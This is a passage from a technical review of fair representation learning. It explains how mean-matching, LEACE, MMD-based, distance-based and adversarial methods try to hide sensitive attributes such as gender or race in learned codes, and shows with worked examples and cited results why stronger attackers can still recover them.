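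This evidence supports a mean penalty less than it supports LEACE, because it comes largely from networks that nobody trained to hide the feature in question. A mean penalty acts during training, so an encoder can satisfy it by shifting information about S from the averages into the spread of the units or the correlations between them. Belrose and colleagues would like to build LEACE into training, but they themselves leave open whether training would "circumvent" it by encoding protected attributes in completely nonlinear ways.

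"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear attacker without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a code could contain S in encrypted form. The conjecture is a good reason to be wary of stronger promises, but it doesn't imply that the leakage remaining after LEACE is small.

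The biography experiment also shows that a benefit can shrink when a recipient builds a new model. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in the profession classifier's true positive rate, which is the share of a profession's members it identifies correctly. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit. When they refitted the classifier on the edited codes, accuracy rose slightly to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns averages over everyone, not over the members of one profession.

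### Logistic regression and a single unit

Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) make a more recent argument for equal averages in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*. They state a theorem that the best logistic regression for predicting S ignores any unit whose average is the same in both groups. They also state a companion theorem that a unit's weight approaches zero as the gap between its averages shrinks relative to the unit's size.

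They find this useful because the last layer of a neural network classifier is a logistic regression, and the earlier layers act as its encoder. If the encoder's average output is the same for each group, the last layer cannot use S, even if the code still contains it. Logistic regression also has a convex loss, so a standard optimiser is certain to find the best logistic regression attacker. An auditor who tests a code with a neural network instead can never be sure that a better-trained network would not recover S more accurately.

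In their tests on the Adult data, logistic regression predicted gender from the code with 51.7% accuracy and deep neural networks with 57.5%, where chance is 50%. These figures don't isolate the effect of equal averages, because the penalty also pushes each unit's variance towards 1 in both groups.

The theorem is correct when the averages agree on every unit, as follows from the equivalence above, but it is not correct for a single unit. In the LEACE example, u₁ has the same average in both groups, but u₂ − u₁ equals S, so the best predictor gives u₁ a large negative weight. The proof correctly shows that a unit with equal averages has zero covariance with the fitted prediction, but the next step, that its weight is therefore zero, doesn't follow if the unit is correlated with others.

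Statisticians call such a unit a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts for age. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the best weights for two normally distributed units when their covariances are the same in both groups and only one unit's average differs between the groups. The other unit still gets a nonzero weight whenever the two are correlated. A data holder therefore cannot treat a unit as safe just because its group averages match, and has to equalise the averages of all the units.

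### Linear scores and linear decisions

*LEACE* lists statistical parity of every linear classifier as another condition equivalent to equal averages. An appendix defines parity as equal average outputs across groups, where the output is the linear score before any cut-off. Zemel and colleagues had already proved that equal averages are sufficient for parity in this sense. The equivalence does not hold if parity has its usual meaning of equal acceptance rates, as the lender example showed.

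The same distinction matters for attacks on S, because the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss and so the theorem does not limit it. Suppose the groups are equal in size and M₁ is 0.1 for everyone in group A. In group B, M₁ is 0 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0.1, so the code linearly guards S, and the best logistic regression gives everyone the same probability of belonging to group A. Yet an attacker who guesses "B" whenever M₁ is below 0.05 and "A" otherwise is right about all of group A and 90% of group B, or 95% of people overall.

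This rule is a linear score with a cut-off. Logistic regression doesn't find it because a convex loss depends on how wrong a prediction is. The few people in group B with M₁ = 1 lie so far on the wrong side that their losses cancel the gains from everyone else. The abstract of *LEACE* describes a method that "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". The theorem supports this for classifiers judged by a convex loss, but not for every linear rule with a cut-off.

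He and colleagues make a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Equal averages do not guarantee that every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, the value for guessing. In the example, M₁ itself ranks a random member of group A above a random member of group B 90% of the time.

### Leaks through a recipient's predictions

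S can leak through the predictions of an ordinary linear classifier, even if no attacker examines the code. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied this for log-linear models, which include logistic regression and its multiclass extension. They found that the number of classes makes a large difference.

Their main example has two units. Suppose half of group A has the code (1, 1) and half has (−1, −1), while half of group B has (−1, 1) and half has (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the code linearly guards S. A recipient then trains a classifier to predict one of four professions, and its weights happen to be 3 × (1, 1), 3 × (−1, 1), 3 × (−1, −1) and 3 × (1, −1). Someone at (1, 1) gets scores of 6, 0, −6 and 0, which the softmax turns into a probability of 99.5% for the first profession. Each of the other three codes likewise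 leads to its own profession. Anyone who sees only the predicted profession can therefore tell the person's group, because group A always gets the first or third profession and group B the second or fourth.

All four scores are linear in the code, and each has the same average in both groups. The leak comes from choosing the largest score, which is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a classifier that leaks the attribute this way exists whenever linear boundaries divide the codes into regions that each contain only one group.

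They also looked for such leaks in BERT's codes for biographies, after using RLACE to hide gender. They trained classifiers with four to eight classes to reveal gender, and the resulting labels contained almost all the information about it. This shows that such labels exist, but not that a recipient would produce them by accident. In a separate test with pairs of real professions, the predictions of ordinary two-class classifiers leaked far less than the original codes.

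For a yes-or-no task, Ravfogel and colleagues can bound the leak, again because a decision can serve as a guess at S. If the groups are equal in size and no linear rule with a cut-off guesses S with accuracy above ½ + ε, the groups' acceptance rates under any such rule differ by at most 2ε. (They state the limit as 4ε because they add the gap in rejections to the gap in acceptances.) So if the best such rule guesses S correctly 52% of the time, the acceptance gap is at most 4 percentage points.

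However, this bound assumes a limit on accuracy, which equal averages do not provide. In the example where M₁ is 0.1 throughout group A, the best rule is right 95% of the time, so ε is 0.45. A recipient who accepts everyone with M₁ below 0.05 accepts nobody in group A and 90% of group B, which is the largest gap the bound allows. Ravfogel and colleagues treat accuracy separately because a classifier that always assigns a probability of just over one half to the correct group is always right, yet has nearly the same logarithmic loss as a coin toss.

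A linear attacker may also know the task label Y, for instance because the data holder releases it with the codes. Suppose that 80% of men and 20% of women have Y = 1, and that in both groups a linear score averages one point higher for people with Y = 1 than for people with Y = 0. Men and women can then have the same overall average only if women average 0.6 points more than men with the same Y. He and colleagues prove the general result that if Y and the sensitive attribute S are associated and the code still carries a linear signal about Y, groups with equal overall averages must have unequal averages within at least one class of Y.

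### Averages that are only nearly equal

The theorem also requires exact equality, and small gaps between averages can add up over many units, just as small differences in spread do. Suppose the groups are equal in size and 768 independent, normally distributed units each have a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between the group averages. With one unit, the best linear rule guesses S with 52% accuracy. With all 768, the distance between the group averages is 0.1 × √768 = 2.8 standard deviations, and the accuracy is 92%. Zemel and colleagues reported a small value for the largest gap on any single unit, which doesn't show that a linear attacker with the whole code will fail.

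LEACE makes the group averages exactly equal only on the data used to fit it. Its estimate of the direction to remove contains sampling error, so the averages still differ somewhat in the wider population. He and colleagues show that when the original difference is large compared with this error, the squared length of the remaining difference in whitened coordinates is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of units and n is the number of people in the fitting data. For two groups of equal size, it is roughly 4d/n. With 768 units and 10,000 people, the averages remain 0.55 standard deviations apart. If the codes are normally distributed, an attacker who knew the true averages could guess S with 61% accuracy. With 100,000 people, the accuracy falls to 53%.

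An audit can miss this remainder completely. Suppose an auditor trains a logistic regression to predict S on the same data used to fit LEACE. The group averages agree exactly on that sample, so training that starts from zero weights leaves them unchanged. The model then makes the same prediction for everyone, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, even on new people. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) therefore treats such a score only as a check of the algebra, and uses separate samples to fit the eraser, train the attacker and test the attacker. When He and colleagues kept the samples separate for photographs of faces, linear attackers had an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the network that produced the codes.

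## The view that whole distributions should be matched with a fixed distance

If the codes have the same distribution in both groups, the total variation distance between the groups is zero and no attack works. But that distance makes a poor training penalty because it depends on the probability density of the codes, which is hard to estimate from a sample when the code has many units. Researchers who want to match whole distributions therefore use other distances, with fixed formulas that apply directly to two samples of codes.

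### From average units to average features

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends the mean penalty by comparing the averages of other quantities besides the units. Choose a list of functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, called features, such as the square of a unit or the product of two units. For a code u, the squared MMD between groups A and B is

MMD² = Σⱼ (average of φⱼ(u) in A − average of φⱼ(u) in B)²

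Expanding each bracket gives the square of A's average, plus the square of B's average, minus twice their product. The square of an average is itself an average over pairs: take every pair of people in the group, multiply their values of φⱼ, and average the results. The features therefore enter only through the sum k(u, u′) = Σⱼ φⱼ(u)φⱼ(u′). This function is the kernel, and it acts as a measure of how similar two codes are. In terms of the kernel,

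MMD² = (average of k within A) + (average of k within B) − 2 × (average of k between A and B)

This formula needs only the kernel, so the list of features can be infinitely long.

With the linear kernel k(u, u′) = u·u′, the features are the units themselves, and MMD² is the sum of the squared gaps between the group averages of each unit. LFR sums the absolute gaps instead, but both penalties are zero exactly when the group averages are equal for every unit.

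The quadratic kernel (1 + u·u′)² adds second moments. For a single unit it expands to 1 + 2uu′ + u²u′², so the features are 1, √2·u and u². With several units, the features also include the product of every pair of units.

The Gaussian kernel exp(−g‖u − u′‖²) has infinitely many features. For a single unit it factors into exp(−gu²) × exp(−gu′²) × exp(2guu′), and the power series of the last factor contains every power of uu′. With this kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

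In the example where M₁ is 0 or 1 in group A and always 0.5 in group B, half of the pairs within A have equal values, which gives a Gaussian kernel value (with g = 1) of 1. The other half are 1 apart and have a kernel value of 0.368, so the average within A is 0.684. The average within B is 1. Every pair between the groups is 0.5 apart and has a kernel value of 0.779. MMD² is therefore 0.684 + 1 − 2 × 0.779 = 0.126.

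The table gives MMD² for this example and two others from earlier. The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Difference between the groups | Linear | Quadratic | Gaussian, g = 1 | Gaussian, g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit: 0 or 1 against 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.126 | 0.00002 |
| Two units: correlation of +0.8 against −0.8 | 0 | 5.12 | 0.121 | 0.0009 |
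| Three units: product of +1 against −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.473 | 0.00003 |

### A kernel that is too wide or too narrow

A small g makes the Gaussian kernel wide, so even distant codes count as similar. As a result, the penalty in the last column is tiny even where an attacker can identify everyone's group, although it is still positive, as the theorem requires.

For a single unit and a small g, a small gap between the averages adds about 2g × (gap)² to MMD². If the averages are equal, a difference in variance adds about 3g² × (difference in variance)². With g = 0.01, the code that reveals everyone's group is therefore penalised no more than a gap of 0.03 between the averages. The three-unit code has an MMD² of about 32g³, so each higher order of moment multiplies the contribution by another factor of g. A badly chosen width can make a penalty on all moments act almost like a penalty on the mean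 alone.

A kernel that is too narrow, with a very large g, fails differently because it treats each code as similar only to itself. The MMD² computed from samples of N₀ and N₁ people from the two groups is then about 1/N₀ + 1/N₁ regardless of how much the groups differ, so it provides almost no signal for training.

An early experiment suggests that the additional moments can matter. Li, Swersky and Zemel (2014), in *Learning unbiased features*, trained a neural network to recognise 38 people in photographs, with an MMD penalty on the differences between five lighting directions. The network identified 72% of the test photographs correctly without the penalty, 78% with a linear kernel and 82% with a Gaussian kernel. These figures measure recognition rather than leakage, and Li and colleagues reported each method's best test result without using a separate validation set.

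### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

The same three researchers and two others then used MMD to hide sensitive attributes in the Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE). An autoencoder has an encoder, which produces the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the record from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each unit of the code, then draws the unit's value at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Training also keeps these distributions close to a prior, a distribution chosen in advance.

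Louizos and colleagues took two steps to keep S out of the code before adding any penalty. They gave S to the decoder directly, so the code doesn't need to carry it, and they used a prior in which the code and S are independent. Training minimises

reconstruction loss + prior term + α × prediction loss for Y + β × MMD²

where MMD² compares the codes of the two groups. The prior for the code depends on Y and on a second latent vector, which covers variation that Y does not explain.

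The independent prior was not enough because the model assumes Y and S are unrelated, while in the data they are often correlated. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have Y = 1, and training puts people with Y = 1 in one region of the code space to make Y easy to predict. A larger share of men than women then ends up in that region, although the prior does not depend on gender. The MMD term compares the codes that men and women actually receive, so it penalises this difference.

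When Louizos and colleagues left out the MMD term, both a linear classifier and a nonlinear one, a random forest, could detect S in the code on the Health data. With the term, only the random forest did better than chance. On Adult, a random forest recovered less about S from VFAE's code than from LFR's.

Other results show that the code kept some information about S. Louizos and colleagues also trained VFAE on Amazon reviews from pairs of product categories, with the category as S. Logistic regression identified the category from the code with 56% to 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Logistic regression beat the random forest on all twelve pairs, which suggests that even the group averages differed. For face photographs, logistic regression's accuracy at identifying which of five lighting directions was used fell from 96% to 57%, which is still high for five options.

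Botros and Tomczak (2018), in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, gave the same explanation for why the prior does not remove information about S from the code, and proposed a penalty on mutual information as an alternative to MMD. But their penalty measures only how much the code depends on S once the record is known, so it is zero for any encoder that ignores S, even if other features in the record reveal S.

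### Random cosines in place of pairs

The kernel formula requires a comparison between every pair of people, so its cost grows with the square of the batch size. Louizos and colleagues avoided this by replacing the infinite list of features with 500 random Fourier features:

ψⱼ(u) = √(2/500) × cos(wⱼ·u + bⱼ)

Each wⱼ is a vector of random normal numbers with variance 2g, and each bⱼ is a random angle. On average, the sum of ψⱼ(u)ψⱼ(u′) over all 500 features equals the Gaussian kernel. The penalty is the squared distance between two lists of 500 averages, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of people. The saving matters mainly for large batches, because a batch of 100 people, the size Louizos and colleagues used, has only 4,950 pairs but requires 50,000 cosines.

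The approximation also weakens the guarantee, because two different distributions can agree on any particular set of 500 averages.

### Matching covariances or characteristic functions

A more modest approach is to match second moments but no higher ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses records by projecting them onto fewer dimensions while losing as little as possible. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) describes a version that equalises the group averages of the projected data, and a variant that also aims to equalise the covariances. In the variant, a smaller value of the setting l brings the covariance matrices closer together but restricts the projection more.

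In the paper's illustration, each group follows a normal distribution. The groups are still easy to tell apart after projections that equalise their averages, while the variant with l = 5, about half the original number of dimensions, hides the difference. This example suits the method because averages and covariances completely determine a normal distribution, but matching covariances would not help with the three-unit code.

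Sinigaglia and colleagues wanted to match distributions completely, so they used the characteristic function, which is the average of exp(i t·u) for each vector t. Its real and imaginary parts are the averages of cos(t·u) and sin(t·u). Two distributions with the same characteristic function at every t are identical. The characteristic-function distance draws vectors t at random and averages the squared difference between the two functions. When the t are normally distributed, this distance is MMD with a Gaussian kernel, so it has the same strengths and problem with kernel width.

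Sinigaglia and colleagues change the target, comparing each group with a standard normal distribution instead of with the other group, because they found that this made training simpler and more stable. Their method also needs no decoder, and its encoder does not take S as an input.

On Adult, a deep neural network predicted gender from their code with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 88.2% from VFAE's code. Always guessing the larger group gives 67.5%. Accuracy in predicting income was 85.0% with their code and 84.2% with VFAE's.

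Accuracy on unequal groups can hide a leak, so the attacker's 67.8% may not mean that almost nothing leaked. In the same comparison, the attacker scored 67.9% against the simpler method, which matches only averages and variances. Yet in the earlier test, where guessing gives 50%, a deep network clearly beat chance on that method's codes.

### Measuring dependence on the attribute directly

MMD compares two groups, but if S is age in years, there are too many groups and too few people in each. Distance covariance avoids this problem by measuring whether pairs of people who are far apart in S also tend to be far apart in their codes. It is zero exactly when the code and S are independent, and it requires no kernel width.

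For two groups, the squared distance covariance simplifies to

2p²(1 − p)² × (2c − a − b)

Here p is the proportion of people in group A, a is the average distance between two people in A, b is the same average for B, and c is the average distance between a person in A and a person in B. In the 0-or-1 example with equal groups, a is 0.5, b is 0 and c is 0.5, which gives 0.0625.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, trained an encoder and a classifier together with a distance covariance penalty. In their experiments, they applied the penalty separately within each class of Y. In one experiment, the classifier predicted the sentiment of a text, and S was the writer's dialect group. Compared with an unconstrained model, the gap in true positive rates between the groups fell from 39.0 to 10.5 percentage points, and the largest gap in acceptance rates at any cut-off fell from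 39.9 to 8.4 points. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.6%.

They then discarded the classifier and trained a new one on the same codes without any fairness penalty, as a recipient might. The two gaps rose only slightly, to 10.9 and 9.1 points. These figures measure decisions about sentiment, not how well an attacker could predict dialect.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) applies the same idea with kernels instead of distances, measuring whether people who are similar in S also have similar codes. It detects any form of dependence when the kernels are Gaussian, but linear kernels limit it to covariance between the units and S, which LEACE removes.

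For two groups, HSIC adds nothing to MMD. If the kernel for S is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD². In the 0-or-1 example with g = 1, this is an eighth of 0.126, or about 0.016. HSIC is more useful for attributes with many values. Shi and colleagues explain that distance covariance is related to HSIC through kernels built from distances. They also cite work from 2019 that used HSIC to translate records into fairer versions in the original data format. Some concept erasure methods use HSIC after training.

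Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, keep MMD but adapt it to attributes such as age. For each value of S, they measure the distance between the codes of people with that value and the codes of everyone, then average the distances. A dataset may contain only one person of a given exact age, so they also include people of similar ages, giving less weight to those further from that age. This avoids dividing people into age bands, whose boundaries can change the result considerably.

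### A distance built from one neuron

In *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that a Gaussian kernel covers only very smooth functions and that its width is hard to choose. They instead use functions of the form max(θ·u + μ, 0), where θ is a direction of length 1 and μ is a number between −1 and 1. Each function is a single neuron with input u and a ReLU activation. The distance is the largest gap between the group averages of any such function.

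In the 0-or-1 example, the best choice is max(M₁ − 0.5, 0). It averages 0.25 in group A and 0 in group B, so the distance is 0.25.

These functions are enough to determine the distribution. For one unit u, the average of max(u − t, 0) falls as t increases, at a rate equal to the share of people with u above t. Groups with the same average for every t therefore have the same distribution of u. For several units, the same argument applies along every direction θ, and the distributions along all directions determine the whole distribution. Park and colleagues prove that, for codes of length at most 1, the distance is zero only when the distributions are equal.

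They also prove that the error in estimating the distance from n people shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the number of units. However, the upper limit on unfairness that they derive from the distance does depend on the number of units. For moderately smooth predictors, this limit is proportional to the distance raised to the power 2β/(d + 3), where d is the number of units and β measures smoothness. With 50 units and β = 1, a distance of 0.001 gives 0.001^(2/53) = 0.77, so the limit is only 23% lower than for a distance of 1. The limit is proportional to the distance itself only for extremely smooth predictors.

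Park and colleagues compared several distances in a simulation where the task was to estimate a treatment's effect by reweighting untreated people to resemble treated people. With 1,000 simulated people, the typical error was 2.08 with the ReLU distance and 3.02 with a Gaussian MMD. The differences were smaller in their fairness experiments, where the ReLU distance compared well with the alternatives on three datasets and performed best on one of them by a small margin.

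Computing the distance requires a search for the best θ and μ. The search can get stuck, so Park and colleagues start it from many random points. In this respect, their method resembles training a very simple attacker.

### Small batches, many units and small penalties

All these guarantees apply when the distance between whole populations is exactly zero. Training estimates this distance from batches of perhaps a hundred people, and it never reaches zero.

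The problem gets worse as the number of units grows. Botros and Tomczak set the kernel width from the size of the code, which for 50 units gives g = 0.01. This is sensible for the code as a whole, since two people with 50 independent standard normal units are an average squared distance of 100 apart. But suppose one unit is 1 or −1 in group A and always 0 in group B, while the other 49 match. An attacker can identify everyone's group from that unit, yet MMD² is only about 0.0001. Even if all 50 units matched, the estimate from a batch with 50 people in each group would have a standard deviation of about 0.003, more than twenty times that value. This noise averages out over many batches, so training may still respond to the leak, but the leak would not be detectable from the penalty on any single batch.

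Sinigaglia and colleagues report that the number of random vectors t needed for a reliable estimate grows rapidly with the number of units. They found their penalties easiest to make effective with codes of one to three units, and they acknowledge that the distance can become less effective in many dimensions.

A penalty may also be small only because the codes are small. Dividing every code by ten has the same effect on a Gaussian kernel as changing g from 1 to 0.01. In the 0-or-1 example, that would cut MMD² from 0.126 to 0.00002, but an attacker could undo the scaling by multiplying by ten. Distance covariance has the same weakness, since dividing the codes by ten also divides its squared value by ten. Matching each group to a standard normal distribution prevents this, because shrunken codes no longer match the target.

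A small MMD limits how far a smooth function's average can differ between groups. Every function that the kernel covers has a norm, which is larger for steeper functions, and the gap between the function's group averages is at most its norm times the MMD. With an MMD² of 0.00002, the MMD is 0.0043, so a score that averages 1 in one group and 0 in the other must have a norm of at least 230. A small MMD therefore protects against a recipient who uses only smooth functions, but it may not protect against one who uses a sharp cut-off. Shi and colleagues prove a similar limit for distance covariance, and their version for yes-or-no decisions needs an additional term for how badly smooth functions approximate the cut-off.

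### Minimising the power of a test

Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, respond to several of these problems by minimising the power of an MMD two-sample test to tell the two groups' codes apart, instead of minimising the distance itself. A two-sample test uses samples from two groups to decide whether their distributions differ, and its power is the probability that it detects a real difference. They simultaneously maximise the power of a similar test to tell apart people with different values of Y.

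Power takes sampling noise into account. In the version they use, the test splits the data into b blocks of B people, computes MMD² in each block and averages the results. Its power is approximately

Φ(√b × MMD² / σ − t)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimate from one block, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and t is 1.645 for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the groups are identical, the power is 5%. If MMD² is half of σ and there are 16 blocks, the power is about 64%.

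Deka and Sutherland first tried a more common MMD test without blocks. Its threshold depends on the codes, so they had to re-estimate it throughout training by shuffling people between the groups. This took a lot of computation, and training rarely brought the power below about 50%. The block test has a constant threshold. They used only its formula, without dividing the data into blocks, so a small batch (64 in their training) can give a rough estimate of the power of a much larger test.

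To address the problem of width, they use a grid of Gaussian kernels with different widths and penalise the one with the highest power. They found that this produced fairer codes than a single kernel, because the encoder could no longer keep information about S at a scale that the single kernel missed.

Deka and Sutherland tested the method on Adult, on criminal records from Florida and on health insurance records. With a strong enough penalty, neural networks trained to predict S from the codes did no better than always guessing the larger group. They then applied an MMD test with a trained kernel to 64 people at a time, and found it far more sensitive to leakage than classifier accuracy.

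They also took codes trained to predict patients' risk of death and used them for five other medical predictions, with age as S. The classifiers for these new tasks had no fairness penalty. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-B-Fair, matching the groups overall | 69.9% | 21.0 |
| MMD-B-Fair, matching within each class of Y | 69.5% | 11.0 |
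| Penalty based on a single sigmoid neuron | 71.5% | 28.7 |
| Penalty based on mutual information | 60.1% | 1.5 |

The second version is a reasonable compromise, but neither version removed S from these codes. On one task, the version that matches the groups overall left a gap of 34 points. The total variation bound implies that an attacker could guess the age group from that code with a balanced accuracy of at least 67%. Deka and Sutherland explain that this version works poorly when S and Y are strongly correlated, because it has to make one pair of groups indistinguishable while keeping a very similar pair distinguishable.

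MMD-B-Fair also tested whether power was necessary by minimising the distance itself on Adult, divided by its noise but not converted into power. The penalty overwhelmed the rest of training, and the codes were perfectly fair but useless for predicting income. This supports using power, although a smaller weight on the distance might also have helped. Park and colleagues later found the opposite problem with MMD-B-Fair, which had difficulty reducing the gap in average scores below a certain level in their experiments.

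## The view that leakage should be tested by an adversary or bounded for every attacker

A fixed distance such as MMD depends on choices researchers make before training, and an encoder can keep information about S in differences between the groups that the chosen kernel barely measures. An adversary is a second neural network that learns to predict S from the code while the encoder is training, so it can adapt as the codes change. But one adversary's failure doesn't prove that every other attacker would fail, so some researchers instead calculate a limit on how well any attacker could predict S.

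### How adversarial training works

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought this method to fair representation learning. They borrowed it from domain adaptation, where the aim is to produce codes that don't reveal which of two datasets a record came from. Their model has an encoder, a decoder, a predictor of Y, and an adversary that outputs a probability ŝ that S = 1. The first three minimise

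α × reconstruction loss + γ × prediction loss for Y − β × adversary's loss for S

Training alternates between two kinds of step:

1. Take a random batch of people, hold the encoder fixed, and adjust the adversary to lower its logarithmic loss, so that it predicts S better.
2. Take another batch, hold the adversary fixed, and adjust the other three networks to lower the sum above. Because of the minus sign, the encoder changes the codes in ways that raise the adversary's loss.

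Without the first two terms, the encoder could defeat any adversary by giving everyone the same code.

Edwards and Storkey call the procedure a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to converge. The encoder gets weak gradients when the adversary is very good and uninformative ones when it is very poor. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%.

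Their method gave better combinations of accuracy and statistical parity than LFR over most of the range they tried, both on Adult and on hospital records with race as S. They measured both on the decisions of a logistic regression trained together with the encoder, and didn't train a new attacker on the finished codes. They also left open when an adversary is preferable to MMD.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* keeps this design, under the name LAFTR, but changes what the adversary h maximises:

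(average of h when S = 1) + (average of 1 − h when S = 0) − 1

If h always outputs 0 or 1, this score is twice h's balanced accuracy minus 1, so a balanced accuracy of 60% gives 0.20. But the logarithmic loss can misdirect the adversary when one group is much larger than the other.

The best possible adversary scores exactly d, the total variation distance between the groups' codes, and no recipient's acceptance gap can exceed that score. But training may not find the best adversary. If a trained adversary scores 0.05, d is at least 0.05 but could still be 0.50.

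LAFTR's designers tested it on health insurance records, with age as S. A new neural network predicted the age group from LAFTR's codes with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for codes trained without a fairness term and about 74% for always guessing the larger group. They also tried an adversary that was given only the model's predictions and the true labels, not the code. The MMD between the groups was almost as small as with LAFTR (0.000034 compared with 0.000027), but the new network still reached 78.7%. A classifier could therefore detect a leak even when the single-kernel MMD was close to zero.

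### What the adversary can detect

In the earlier example, M₁ is 0 or 1 in group A and always 0.5 in group B, and the groups are the same size. Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression, ŝ = σ(wM₁ + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and S = 1 for group A. Because the group averages are equal, its best fit is w = 0 and b = 0, which gives everyone a 50% probability of being in group A.

The adversary affects the encoder only through the slope of its loss with respect to M₁, which is

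(ŝ − S) × w

When w = 0, this slope is zero for every person. The adversary therefore has no effect on the encoder's training, even though the code reveals everyone's group.

If the adversary has a hidden layer with two units, max(M₁ − 0.5, 0) and max(0.5 − M₁, 0), their sum is |M₁ − 0.5|, which is 0.5 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B. The output σ(8|M₁ − 0.5| − 2) then gives members of group A an 88% probability of being in group A, and members of group B a 12% probability. For a member of group A with M₁ = 1, the slope of the adversary's loss with respect to M₁ is (0.88 − 1) × 8 ≈ −0.95, so the encoder can raise the loss by lowering M₁ towards 0.5. For members of group A with M₁ = 0, it can raise the loss by increasing M₁. Both changes reduce the difference in spread between the groups.

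If the adversary trains further and reaches σ(20|M₁ − 0.5| − 5), it assigns group A a probability of 99.3%, but the slope shrinks to −0.13, which is the weak gradient that Edwards and Storkey described.

The adversary's power determines which moments training equalises. With the logarithmic loss, training against a logistic regression on the units can only push the group averages together. If the regression also receives squares and pairwise products of the units, training can equalise variances and covariances too. But this adversary still could not detect the attribute in the three-unit code, where the groups differ only in the product of all three units. That would require a hidden layer or products of three units as inputs.

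The choice of loss matters too. LAFTR's objective is not convex, so even a single steep sigmoid can act as a cut-off at 0.75. It then classifies half of group A and all of group B correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 75%.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, train a critic to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the groups' codes. This is the smallest average distance that one group's codes must move to match the other group's distribution, and it is 0.5 in the 0-or-1 example. It also equals the largest gap between the group averages of any function of the code whose slope never exceeds 1.

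But their critic is linear, and they limit each of its weights to between −c and c. The largest gap such a critic can find is

c × Σₖ | average of unit k in group A − average of unit k in group B |

This is LFR's mean penalty multiplied by c, and it is zero in the example. Feng and colleagues say their method ensures that no classifier can predict S better than random guessing, but training with a linear critic doesn't guarantee this.

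### New attackers after adversarial training

The best-known evidence against trusting the adversary comes from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). Elazar and Goldberg trained a recurrent neural network on tweets to predict either sentiment, inferred from emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary with one hidden layer to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age group from the network's latent code. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

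The adversary's accuracy stayed around 50% during training, as if the codes contained no information about the attribute. The encoder was then frozen, and a new attacker with the same architecture as the adversary was trained on codes of the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | New attacker, encoder trained without an adversary | New attacker, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
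| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

If a recipient used the 63.1% attacker's guesses as decisions, the groups' acceptance rates would differ by 26 points. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the first test with 166,000 tweets the encoder had never seen, the attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The race labels came from a model based on location and word use, so race was unusually easy to predict from text. But gender and age, whose labels came from manual annotation, also leaked.

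This failure is more troubling than the linear adversary's, because the attacker had the same architecture as the adversary. One likely explanation is that the adversary is trained against an encoder that keeps changing, so it never reaches its best weights for any one version of the encoder.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by widening its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raising its weight in the loss, and using several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the main task. When they made race and sentiment correlated, wider adversaries raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

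Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, found larger failures on Adult, with gender as S. Guessing gives 50% on their measure.

| Method | Adversary of the kind used in training | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% |

The adversary used to train LAFTR had one hidden layer of 8 units, while the stronger attacker had three layers of 200. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the codes was enough to reveal the leakage. MaxEnt-ARL is the clearest example of the problem, because the kind of adversary used in training detected no leakage in its codes.

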